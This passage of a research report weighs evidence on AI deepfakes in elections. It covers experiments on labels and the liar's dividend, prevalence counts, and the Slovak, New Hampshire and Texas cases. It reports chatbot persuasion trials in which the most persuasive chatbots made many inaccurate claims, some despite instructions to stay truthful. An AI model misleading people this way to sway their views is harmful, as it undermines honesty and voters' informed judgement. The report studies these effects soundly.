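The public was usually poor at detecting forgeries in the historical cases too, so current AI threatens expert verification more than public detection. None of these experiments measures the effect on experts, because they all test ordinary viewers.

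### Warnings, labels and fact-checks

Geissler and colleagues tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans: written tips, tips with example images, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images. Participants then judged 15 images as real or fake. The best lessons improved deepfake detection by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real images. Earlier lessons had often taught people to distrust real images too.

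That gain in spotting fakes was among people who had just been told to look for them. It is less certain that a warning protects the politician in the fake. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. A point-by-point fact-check shown right after the video lowered belief in it even further but did nothing to restore the politician's reputation. But Dan found that journalists' fact-checks undid most of the damage.

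The two experiments may disagree because they tested different kinds of fake. Viewers of the Pelosi video already doubted it, so a correction could do little to reduce their belief, and the harm probably came from an unpleasant association. If the people in Dan's experiment believed the scandals, a fact-check could work by persuading them that nothing had happened. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, politician and wording.

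Labels attached to the fake itself have had some success, as *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports. But Geissler and colleagues caution that labels may not be enough, because labelling text as AI-written has not made it less persuasive. Barari and colleagues found that warnings about deepfakes only sometimes reduced their effects, and then only somewhat. Labels also have to stay attached to the fake, and forgers have no reason to add them.

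### Dismissing a genuine scandal as fake

The liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, can arise without any forgery, as long as the audience knows forgeries are possible.

Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an early experiment in which researchers showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The video convinced few of them that Obama had said it, but it made many unsure whether he had.

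Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether a politician can benefit from such doubt. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. None of the politicians was in office or running for it, so the experiments could not affect a real election.

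Participants outside the control group then saw a response from the politician, which the researchers had written. One false denial claimed that there is so much misinformation that nobody can know what is true any more. The other tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for spreading a fake. Two of the experiments showed some people the original video of the remark and others a written account of it.

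The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence in those two experiments. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would lift an average person's support above that of about 58% of the control group.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
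| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The denials worked on independents and members of both parties, though the appeal to loyalty worked best on the politician's own party.

It is less clear why the denials worked. In the first four experiments, they had no consistent effect on whether people believed the scandal. In the fifth, participants answered a plainer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to 36% after one denial and 35% after the other. Some people may have liked a politician who fought back. A single denial did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but trust was already low.

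Video was much harder to deny, perhaps because people assumed it was harder to fake. The wording of the denial may also have mattered. In the video version, the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying a news story is untrue.

The only gain against video came in the 2022 experiment. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021, but that experiment also ran just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found in a more recent experiment that calling genuine audiovisual evidence fake may benefit the person who does it. The protection that video gave in 2021 has probably weakened, as one would expect once people know how easily software can invent a recording.

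Comparing the claim of misinformation with an ordinary denial, which politicians have always had, is a fairer test of what AI contributes. Schiff and colleagues did this in one experiment with 2,996 people, using written reports of scandals. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but by only 0.06 more than a flat denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the old advantage of denying everything. Alternatively, awareness of fakes may have made plain denials more believable too, which Schiff and colleagues could not test.

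Voters also dismiss real recordings without prompting. In the second part of the Warren study, 50% of Republicans accepted a genuine recording of Obama speaking privately to the Russian president, compared with 20% of Democrats. A genuine clip of Trump urging caution over COVID-19 was accepted by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Party loyalty had much less influence on judgements of the deepfakes. Nieman Lab suggests that some participants may have judged whether a clip portrayed the politician fairly as well as whether it was authentic. Republicans may also have been more likely to have seen the Obama clip before.

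If people don't easily accept that a genuine video is fake, they may not accept it about a forged one either, so the target of a forgery may gain little from casting doubt on it. Schiff and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large trials in which AI chatbots tried to change people's political views. Some effects were larger than the drop in Warren's ratings, but the chatbots worked differently from a fake.

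In the *Nature* trial, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their attitude to a candidate (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). Brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less in all three countries the trial covered, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, conversations of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025). Likely Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved only about 1.5 points.

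A four-point shift on this scale could change the votes only of people who were nearly undecided, so it is not the same as a four-point shift in vote share. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

The *Science* trial tested persuasion about policies instead of candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

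Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about nine. When they contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or three to four points.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from conversation. In the two US studies they report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments were big enough to reliably detect a gap of about three points, which smaller studies can miss. The two teams' results on tailoring were closer, since giving the chatbot personal information about a participant added less than half a point in Britain.

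The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to use techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, sometimes made it less persuasive. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

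Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average chatbot | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

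By these figures, the average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim and the most persuasive kind contained between six and seven.

The falsehoods were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making a model produce more facts than it can get right. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AIhub that true claims can also mislead by leaving things out. According to Nature Asia (2025), the chatbots in the *Nature* trial made inaccurate claims even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

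Participants in the *Nature* trial knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. It gave reasons, and they could ask questions and object. A forgery is a single piece of false evidence that depends on people being wrong about where it came from. Once they learn its true source, it no longer counts as evidence, but showing that a machine wrote a chatbot's arguments does not refute them.

A chatbot is most like the Conservatives' leaflets in the British election of 1924, while a deepfake is more like the Zinoviev letter. The trials are therefore evidence about AI's power to campaign, but they provide little evidence about whether AI makes forgery more effective. A chatbot could cite forged documents in its arguments, but neither trial tested that.

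It is also unclear how often the trials' conditions would occur outside a study. Participants were paid, and people who would choose to discuss housing policy with an AI for nine minutes may be rare or already committed to a position. Hackenburg and colleagues say this may be the most important limit on their results.

### What survey experiments leave out

Researchers in a survey experiment show participants the fake, but many voters in a real campaign would never see it. If the Warren video lowered each viewer's rating by 4.5 points and 40% of voters saw it, the average rating among all voters would fall by 1.8 points.

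Fakes in circulation would also reach different people than the experiments did. The Russian trolls of 2016, for example, mostly reached voters who already opposed Hillary Clinton. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, opponents' ratings hardly changed and supporters' ratings fell most. If fakes in circulation mainly reach a politician's opponents, the experiments overstate their effect.

Participants usually see the fake without any reply from its target, which also tends to exaggerate the harm, at least when the target has a good answer. Garfield could print samples of his handwriting beside the Morey letter, and a modern candidate may have the full recording of a speech. But a reply can also hurt the target. After Muskie's reply in New Hampshire, reporters decided that the front-runner looked weak, and no experiment on isolated viewers could reproduce the damage that did.

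For the same reason, experiments can understate the effect of a fake that a gatekeeper accepts. Schiff and colleagues removed news organisations' logos from their material so that people would react to the politician and not to the source. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes acceptance by a gatekeeper, which nearly every influential forgery in the historical record had. A single clip in a feed is closer to one of Secondary Infektion's abandoned posts than to the front page of the *Daily Mail*. The participants are also members of the public, so the experiments have no bearing on how a cabinet or an intelligence service would treat a forged recording.

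Most of the deepfake experiments measure opinions within minutes, and the three-wave one lasted a week. A fake released six months before an election would have to affect opinions for much longer to change votes. The early measurements are relevant to a fake released three days before, since a bad impression that fades in a week would still be there on polling day. None of these experiments tracked how participants voted, so the share of believers who change their vote, the last step in calculating votes moved, remains an assumption.

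## How much synthetic media recent elections contained, and what followed

How much harm fakes do in a real election depends on how many circulate, how widely they spread and how many are meant to deceive. Several teams have counted synthetic media in elections since 2023, and their figures range from 0.1% to 50%, mostly because they counted different things.

### The 2024 tallies

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, using cases collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

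The 78 cases are the ones reporters noticed, so the list has the same selection bias as a list of famous forgeries. It probably leaves out most routine uses of AI, such as drafting emails, which would make the share of deceptive uses look too high. It also leaves out any fake that nobody detected, which would make that share look too low. One of the 78 cases was a video made with a hired actor and no AI.

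Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 cases of AI-generated content going viral in Britain's general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections that summer. VICE (2024) reported their conclusion that there was almost no evidence of AI affecting these elections. But a count of viral posts misses fakes sent through private messaging groups, as well as many small fakes that each reach a few thousand people.

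In an earlier paper, the institute found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17%) and no clear difference between the results and what was expected from polling. The 112 included elections due later in 2024, so the share among those already held was higher. The comparison with polls is also a weak test, because polls often miss by two or three points and a poll taken after a fake appeared already includes any votes the fake changed.

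Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. Because that total included misinformation on all subjects, the AI share of political misinformation alone could be higher. Fact-checkers also see only a small part of what people post, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. Even so, the true share would have to be many times higher for AI to have been the main source of falsehoods on Meta's platforms.

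### Canada's 2025 election

Collecting posts first and then checking them for AI is a better way to measure prevalence, because the sample doesn't depend on what reporters found interesting. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 187,778 image posts about the election, posted on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025. Canadians voted on 28 April.

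The researchers' software flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated, with rates of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. The researchers call any synthetic picture a deepfake, whether or not it shows a real person, so most of these images would not meet this report's definition. Many of the pictures they classed as non-political were simple logo edits or overlays.

They tested the software on 1,220 images from the same platforms that they had checked by hand. It correctly identified 77.9% of the fakes and 99.2% of the real images. These figures allow a rough correction:

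true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The software flagged 5.9% of images. Correcting for its detection rate of 77.9% and its false alarm rate of 0.8% gives (5.9 − 0.8) / (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6%. As the researchers say, the software missed more fakes than it raised false alarms. But real images were so much more common than fakes that about one flagged image in eight was probably genuine, and on Bluesky probably about one in three.

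The researchers then used a language model to sort the flagged images by apparent purpose. Benign and non-political images, such as memes and artwork, made up 49.4%. The rest mocked or attacked people, alleged conspiracies, promoted a party, expressed hatred or imitated real news pictures. About 3% of all the images were therefore synthetic and served one of these purposes, and only some of those were meant to pass as real.

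On X, synthetic images made up 7.9% of image posts but received 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. Most of the accounts that posted many synthetic images had few followers. Images that imitated real news pictures were rarer than the other political categories but got more views.

The study covers a single week and excludes videos, audio and accounts with fewer than 100 followers, so it can't show whether a convincing fake recording circulated. The low view counts are averages, so one fake could have succeeded among thousands that failed. Past forgeries were similarly uneven in their reach. Secondary Infektion's forgeries reached almost nobody, while a single letter reached nearly every newspaper reader in Britain in 1924.

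### What American candidates published

Candidates' own material belongs in a separate category because they publish it under their names. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) gathered websites, posts on X and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American offices from mayor to senator between 2023 and 2025. Detection tools flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated.

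The text figure is more reliable. The detector, Pangram, rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, though it is less reliable on short posts. The figure includes passages that a person and a machine wrote together, so it counts a candidate's page about road repairs that a chatbot polished.

Most of the 6.1% of campaign images flagged as AI-generated could be errors. The team used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge the images and tested it on 340 that earlier researchers had already labelled, half of them as AI-generated. It agreed with the labels on 78.3% of the 340, wrongly passed 16.5% as real and wrongly flagged 5.2% as AI. Those false alarms amount to about 10% of the 170 real images, a higher rate than the 6.1% flagged in the campaigns. The earlier labels may themselves contain mistakes, and the model must have raised false alarms less often on campaign images than in the test,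 or it would have flagged more of them. But the test doesn't show how many of the flagged images were really synthetic.

This also affects the finding on disclosure. Two of the researchers checked 505 of the flagged images on X and found no AI labels. If many of those images were ordinary photographs, they needed no label. The researchers found that one of the websites disclosed any use of AI.

AI use grew between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House. Few states hold regular elections in odd years, so part of the growth may come from a different mix of candidates. Challengers used slightly more AI than incumbents. State laws on AI in elections made no overall difference, which is unsurprising because most cover only deceptive material.

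The researchers did not analyse videos, where most of the deepfakes that worry people would appear. They describe how widely AI has come to be used as an office tool, but they do not count fakes.

### How the definition changes the share

| Who counted | Out of what | AI share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livernoche and colleagues | Images in Canadian election posts, 2025 | 5.9% | Any synthetic image, including jokes and logos |
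| Livernoche and colleagues | The same images | About 3% | Attacks, conspiracy claims, promotion, hatred and imitation news |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Views of image posts on X | 0.1% | Politically harmful images only |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Text from US campaigns, 2023–25 | 7.6% | Anything AI wrote or helped to write |
| Meta | Misinformation found by fact-checkers, 2024 | Under 1% | AI items on politics and social topics |

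These figures measure how common synthetic media was. The Knight review instead measured what share of AI items were deceptive, so its figure, 50%, is much larger. The study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential race put the deceptive share at 21.7%. The two studies drew on different sources and used different tests of deception, so the true share among political deepfakes that attract attention could be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

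The amount of synthetic media counted in an election can depend heavily on whether satire and open simulation are included. In Indonesia in 2024, the political party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, in a video endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). Indonesians knew that Suharto was dead, so the video could sway them only through nostalgia. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but he had led the polls for months.

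American campaigns also used AI openly that year. According to the Social Science Research Council, three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic caller to phone voters. None of these candidates won. A list of AI uses in elections would include all four cases, though none is a forgery.

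The interviews in *Generative Propaganda* help explain why open use is so common. Some of the political content creators interviewed in India made flattering "soft fakes" of their own side or mocking "deep roasts" of the other, and neither needed to fool anyone. The people interviewed in Taiwan, who defend against propaganda, worried less about single fakes than about volume. AI helped propagandists translate and reword a message so that many accounts could repeat it and make an opinion look more popular than it was.

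Interviews can't produce a percentage, and a creator who had made an illegal fake would have reason not to mention it. But the Taiwanese answers suggest that all of the tallies could miss reworded posts. A thousand of these, each expressing an opinion that sounds sincere, would contain no deepfake and might not count as misinformation either.

### Campaigns adopt AI in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns and their allies used synthetic media in paid ads on a large scale for the first time. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, updated its count of these ads several times.

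| Counted by | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% |

The May spending figure is from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September row is from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count is from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The last row is from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck writes that Republican-affiliated groups were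 behind 90% of the ads, but given the October figures, this is probably their share of the spending.

The group found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaign. It began publishing these counts only in 2026 and may have searched less thoroughly before then, so the increase of more than 3,000 times is probably an overestimate. Even so, spending undoubtedly rose enormously.

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, not what the AI cost, and they don't measure deception. The full amount counts whether an ad contains one synthetic handshake in place of stock footage or a fabricated speech. In September, the group did not publish a separate figure for deepfakes.

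The project's staff find the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the ads they already track. They acknowledge that this produces an undercount. It also skews the sample, because a disclaimer makes an ad easy to find, while an unlabelled ad is listed only if somebody notices the AI. The true share of AI ads with a label was therefore probably lower than the 27% in the October count. Convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. The list also covers only advertising, so it leaves out ordinary posts, such as Russia's deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats.

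AI ads were a small part of the campaign. In late May they accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on advertising in races for Congress and governor. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), total spending in House, Senate and governor's races had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the $80 million in AI ads counted in early September was less than 3% of the total.

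The two parties differed sharply in their use of AI. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in their ads, and that many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters viewed the technology more favourably, which made it less risky for their candidates.

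Greenwood describes a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But people do not always vote on such principles, and the penalty for using AI may be small. Scott Brennen, one of the researchers in a 2024 experiment on labels, told Marketplace (2024) that labels hurt the candidate who had used AI only slightly, partly because many viewers did not notice them.

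### The synthetic James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His opponent was Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general.

In spring 2026 the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico within several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past, according to PolitiFact. Some of the ads took Talarico's real statements out of context, and one received millions of views. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that the group spent six figures on a campaign in which a synthetic Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of "Favorite Things".

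Paxton's campaign used the same method. Rogelberg reported that one of its ads showed a synthetic Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a fabricated monologue about God and gender. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) described a realistic Paxton ad in which the synthetic Talarico delivered controversial statements that Talarico had made. The two reports may describe the same ad, since a script can join real phrases to invented ones. Talarico answered that the Paxton campaign was "lying about a candidate in this race" and pointed to his own attempts to ban deepfakes by law.

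Another video showed a smiling Talarico in front of a Texas flag, reading his old social media posts aloud and praising them. The words "AI GENERATED" reportedly appeared in small, faint text in a corner. These details are uncertain because the best description comes from The Slop, a website whose articles appear to be machine-written.

A video like this is only partly comparable to the Morey letter. It has three parts, and each deceives to a different degree.

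- The posts are genuine. Garfield could defeat the Morey letter by proving that he had not written it, but Talarico could not disown his own words. The damage they did would resemble the damage from a leak or an ordinary attack ad.
- The performance is invented. Talarico never read the posts aloud with that expression, and a viewer may dislike him for the manner as much as for the words. In this respect the video is like the synthetic Schumer grinning over a line that Schumer had really given to a reporter.
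- The added comments are invented too, and they come closest to forgery, because they give viewers false evidence of what he thinks.

Whether a video counts as a forgery depends as much on its label as on its script. A viewer who reads the label knows that the scene never happened, so the video can't serve as false evidence the way a letter with Garfield's signature did. But many viewers will miss small, faint text, and the Tydings photograph counts as a forgery despite its small caption. By the same standard, a realistic video with invented remarks and a barely visible label is a borderline case, while one that only reads out real posts under a clear label is not a forgery.

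Reporters described the Talarico ads as AI-generated from the start, so nobody needed to expose them. Any harm the ads did had to come from the real quotations or from a lasting bad impression. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, such impressions could persist even in viewers who disbelieved the fake. Ridout similarly warned Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI-generated and still absorb its misinformation.

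The Texas ads also lacked two of the conditions common among forgeries that mattered. No newspaper, broadcaster or official vouched for them as genuine recordings, and they appeared early enough to give Talarico plenty of time to respond. Citizens for Sanity's came out almost six months before the vote, and Paxton's realistic ad at least eight weeks before. The race therefore tested mockery and repetition, and it could not show what a convincing fake would do in the last three days before a vote.

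### What Talarico's win can show

Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported on NPR that Republicans had lost heavily up and down the ballot and that their strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

He won, so the ads did not decide the race against him, and their code is "no visible effect". His win is more informative than one in a safe seat, because no Democrat had won a statewide election in Texas since 1994. If deepfake campaigns routinely defeated their targets, this one would have had a good chance of succeeding.

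The ads may have lost Talarico votes even though he won. If the national mood gained him eight points and the ads lost him one, he would still have won, and the ads would have looked harmless. Midterm voters usually turn against the president's party, and in 2026 they did so strongly. Paxton was also a vulnerable candidate. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him in 2023 over allegations of corruption, although the state senate acquitted him.

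The volume of other advertising makes it even harder to isolate the deepfakes' effect on Texans' views of Talarico. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas race between 8 and 27 September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). That is nearly as much as advertisers had spent nationwide on known AI ads by 11 October. Outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the Texas spending, while Paxton spent almost nothing.

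The national result doesn't show whether the ads helped or backfired either. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising and lost heavily, but the party was heading for losses because of the political climate, and AI ads were a small part of its spending. Even if they had worked twice as well as ordinary ads, the effect would have been too small to see in the results. Talarico and the other targets are also not a random sample of candidates. Campaigns attack the opponents who threaten them most, so the most deepfaked candidates are likely to be strong ones, who would do well even if each fake lost them some votes.

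Three comparisons could do better. The first, which helped in the Tydings case, is with other candidates of the same party. If Talarico ran well behind other Democrats on the Texas ballot after allowing for their opponents, that would suggest damage. The second is between neighbouring counties that receive different television stations, only some of which carried the AI ads. The third is to show the ads to randomly chosen people and measure the change in their voting intentions. Campaigns do this routinely before they buy airtime, but they rarely publish the results and have little reason to reveal that an expensive ad failed.

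## Recent cases in which an AI fake is said to have mattered

Most claims that an AI fake changed an election result concern a few cases, especially Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election and New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary. Like the Zinoviev letter, these fakes are famous because people thought they worked. If AI fakes often have large effects, those effects should be easier to find in these cases than in a random sample of fakes.

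### The Šimečka recording, Slovakia, 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a two-minute recording of a conversation that never happened began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist. "It's my words, but not my sentences," Tódová told The Times in *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). In another fake, released a few days earlier, Šimečka appeared to plan to double the price of beer.

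Robert Fico's Smer party, which promised to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.94% to 17.96%, according to Deloy's *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia* (2023). Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, which encouraged the idea that Šimečka lost because of the recording.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the recording spread. The first public copy appeared at 12:05 on the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, who had forwarded it from a private account. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 15:00. The known copies had more than 100,000 views on Facebook, 30,000 on Instagram and 13,000 on Telegram. A Slovak disinformation analyst told The Times that hundreds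 of thousands of people had heard it. Nobody can check that figure, because people also shared the recording by email and private message.

The police warned the public about AI fakes an hour after Marček's post. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published their findings shortly before ten that night, and Facebook then flagged the recording as false. But Slovak law restricts election coverage in the last two days of a campaign, so fewer voters may have heard the denials than would have a week earlier.

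If the recording had turned people against Šimečka, his party should have finished well below its final polls. PolitPro's *Slovakia's Parliamentary Election* lists five polls dated 27 September, the day before the recording appeared. The table compares their averages with the result.

| Party | Average of five final polls | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smer | 19.1% | 22.9% | +3.8 |
| Progressive Slovakia | 18.7% | 18.0% | −0.7 |
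| Hlas (a breakaway from Smer) | 12.6% | 14.7% | +2.1 |
| Republika (far right) | 7.4% | 4.8% | −2.6 |
| Sme Rodina (populist right) | 4.5% | 2.2% | −2.3 |

Progressive Slovakia finished about where it had polled, and only two of the five polls had put it ahead, each by 0.3 points. Smer's gain was larger than any loss by Progressive Slovakia and closer in size to the losses of Republika and Sme Rodina, which suggests that some of those two parties' voters moved to Smer at the end of the campaign.

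The exit polls are not evidence that the recording influenced the vote. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and these voters had already had two days to hear the recording, so any difference between the poll and the count is a polling error. *Beyond the deepfake hype* attributes the error to distrustful Fico supporters being unwilling to talk to pollsters.

Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave the same explanation and said the party's analysis showed it did better than its rivals among voters who decided late. A losing party has a motive to blame a forgery, so its denial carries some weight.

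The recording could still have helped Smer by bringing Šimečka's opponents out to vote, as a Slovak fact-checker suggested to The Times. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it played a key role in this way, but concedes that the analysis is speculative. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so it would have come first without the recording even if each of the roughly 143,000 known views had brought out a different Smer voter who would otherwise have stayed at home. If 300,000 people heard the recording, about half of them would have had to be such voters for it to change which party came first.

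Finishing first did not settle who would govern, however. Smer, Hlas and the nationalist SNS formed a coalition with 79 of the 150 seats. Progressive Slovakia, Hlas and two smaller parties would have had 82, so Hlas and its leader, Peter Pellegrini, could choose either side. SNS cleared the 5% parliamentary threshold by only 0.62 points, or about 18,000 votes. If it had fallen short, Smer and Hlas would have had about 74 seats and needed another partner. A fake could plausibly shift that many votes, but SNS won 5.6% after averaging 5.7% in the final polls, so there is no sign that a fake did so.

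Other explanations for Fico's victory have better support. Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025), in *A Narrow Path to Victory*, surveyed voters in the days after the election and found that they had responded well to Smer's message of strong leadership and its promises to particular groups. The previous government had collapsed after infighting, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted it. *Beyond the deepfake hype* also cites long-standing sympathy for Russia and years of pro-Russian disinformation, and calls the claim that a deepfake swung the election "reductive".

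The same review warns against dismissing the recording, because nobody can see how far it spread in private messages and because politicians shared it. Up to 54% of Slovaks feared election fraud, and Smer and Republika had campaigned on the subject, so the forgery fitted what many people believed. Those people were also the least likely to vote for Šimečka. The case is coded "no visible effect", though some doubt remains about its effect on turnout.

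### The Biden robocall, New Hampshire, 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received an automated phone call in a voice like President Joe Biden's. The message used "malarkey", a favourite word of his, and told them to save their vote for November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with commercial voice software. Kramer's contractors placed 9,581 calls, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Kramer had picked that number because people are more likely to answer a local call.

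Biden was not on the ballot because the national party had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and the state voted early anyway. Supporters had to write in his name, which made the primary an unusually good target for a message telling them not to vote.

Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). About 125,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, and Biden took about 64% to runner-up Dean Phillips's 20% (Center for Politics, 2024). His lead of roughly 54,000 votes was more than five times the number of calls. If 30% of the people called had believed the message and 5% of those had stayed home, the rates used earlier in the middle case for a widely shared fake, Biden would have lost about 144 votes.

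Turnout figures can't confirm or rule out an effect of that size. Turnout was roughly twice that of 2012, but Barack Obama had no serious opponent that year, while Biden had a challenger and an organised write-in campaign. The three voters who later sued Kramer all recognised the call as fake and voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), but people who sue over a fake call are hardly typical. The code for this case is "no visible effect".

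The legal consequences were much larger than the electoral ones, but less complete than early reports suggested. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for disguising the caller ID, not for imitating Biden. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. The defence argued that the primary was a straw poll the national party had not approved, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

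In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He had not appeared in court, so the judge ruled without a trial. Kramer said he would not pay the damages or the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

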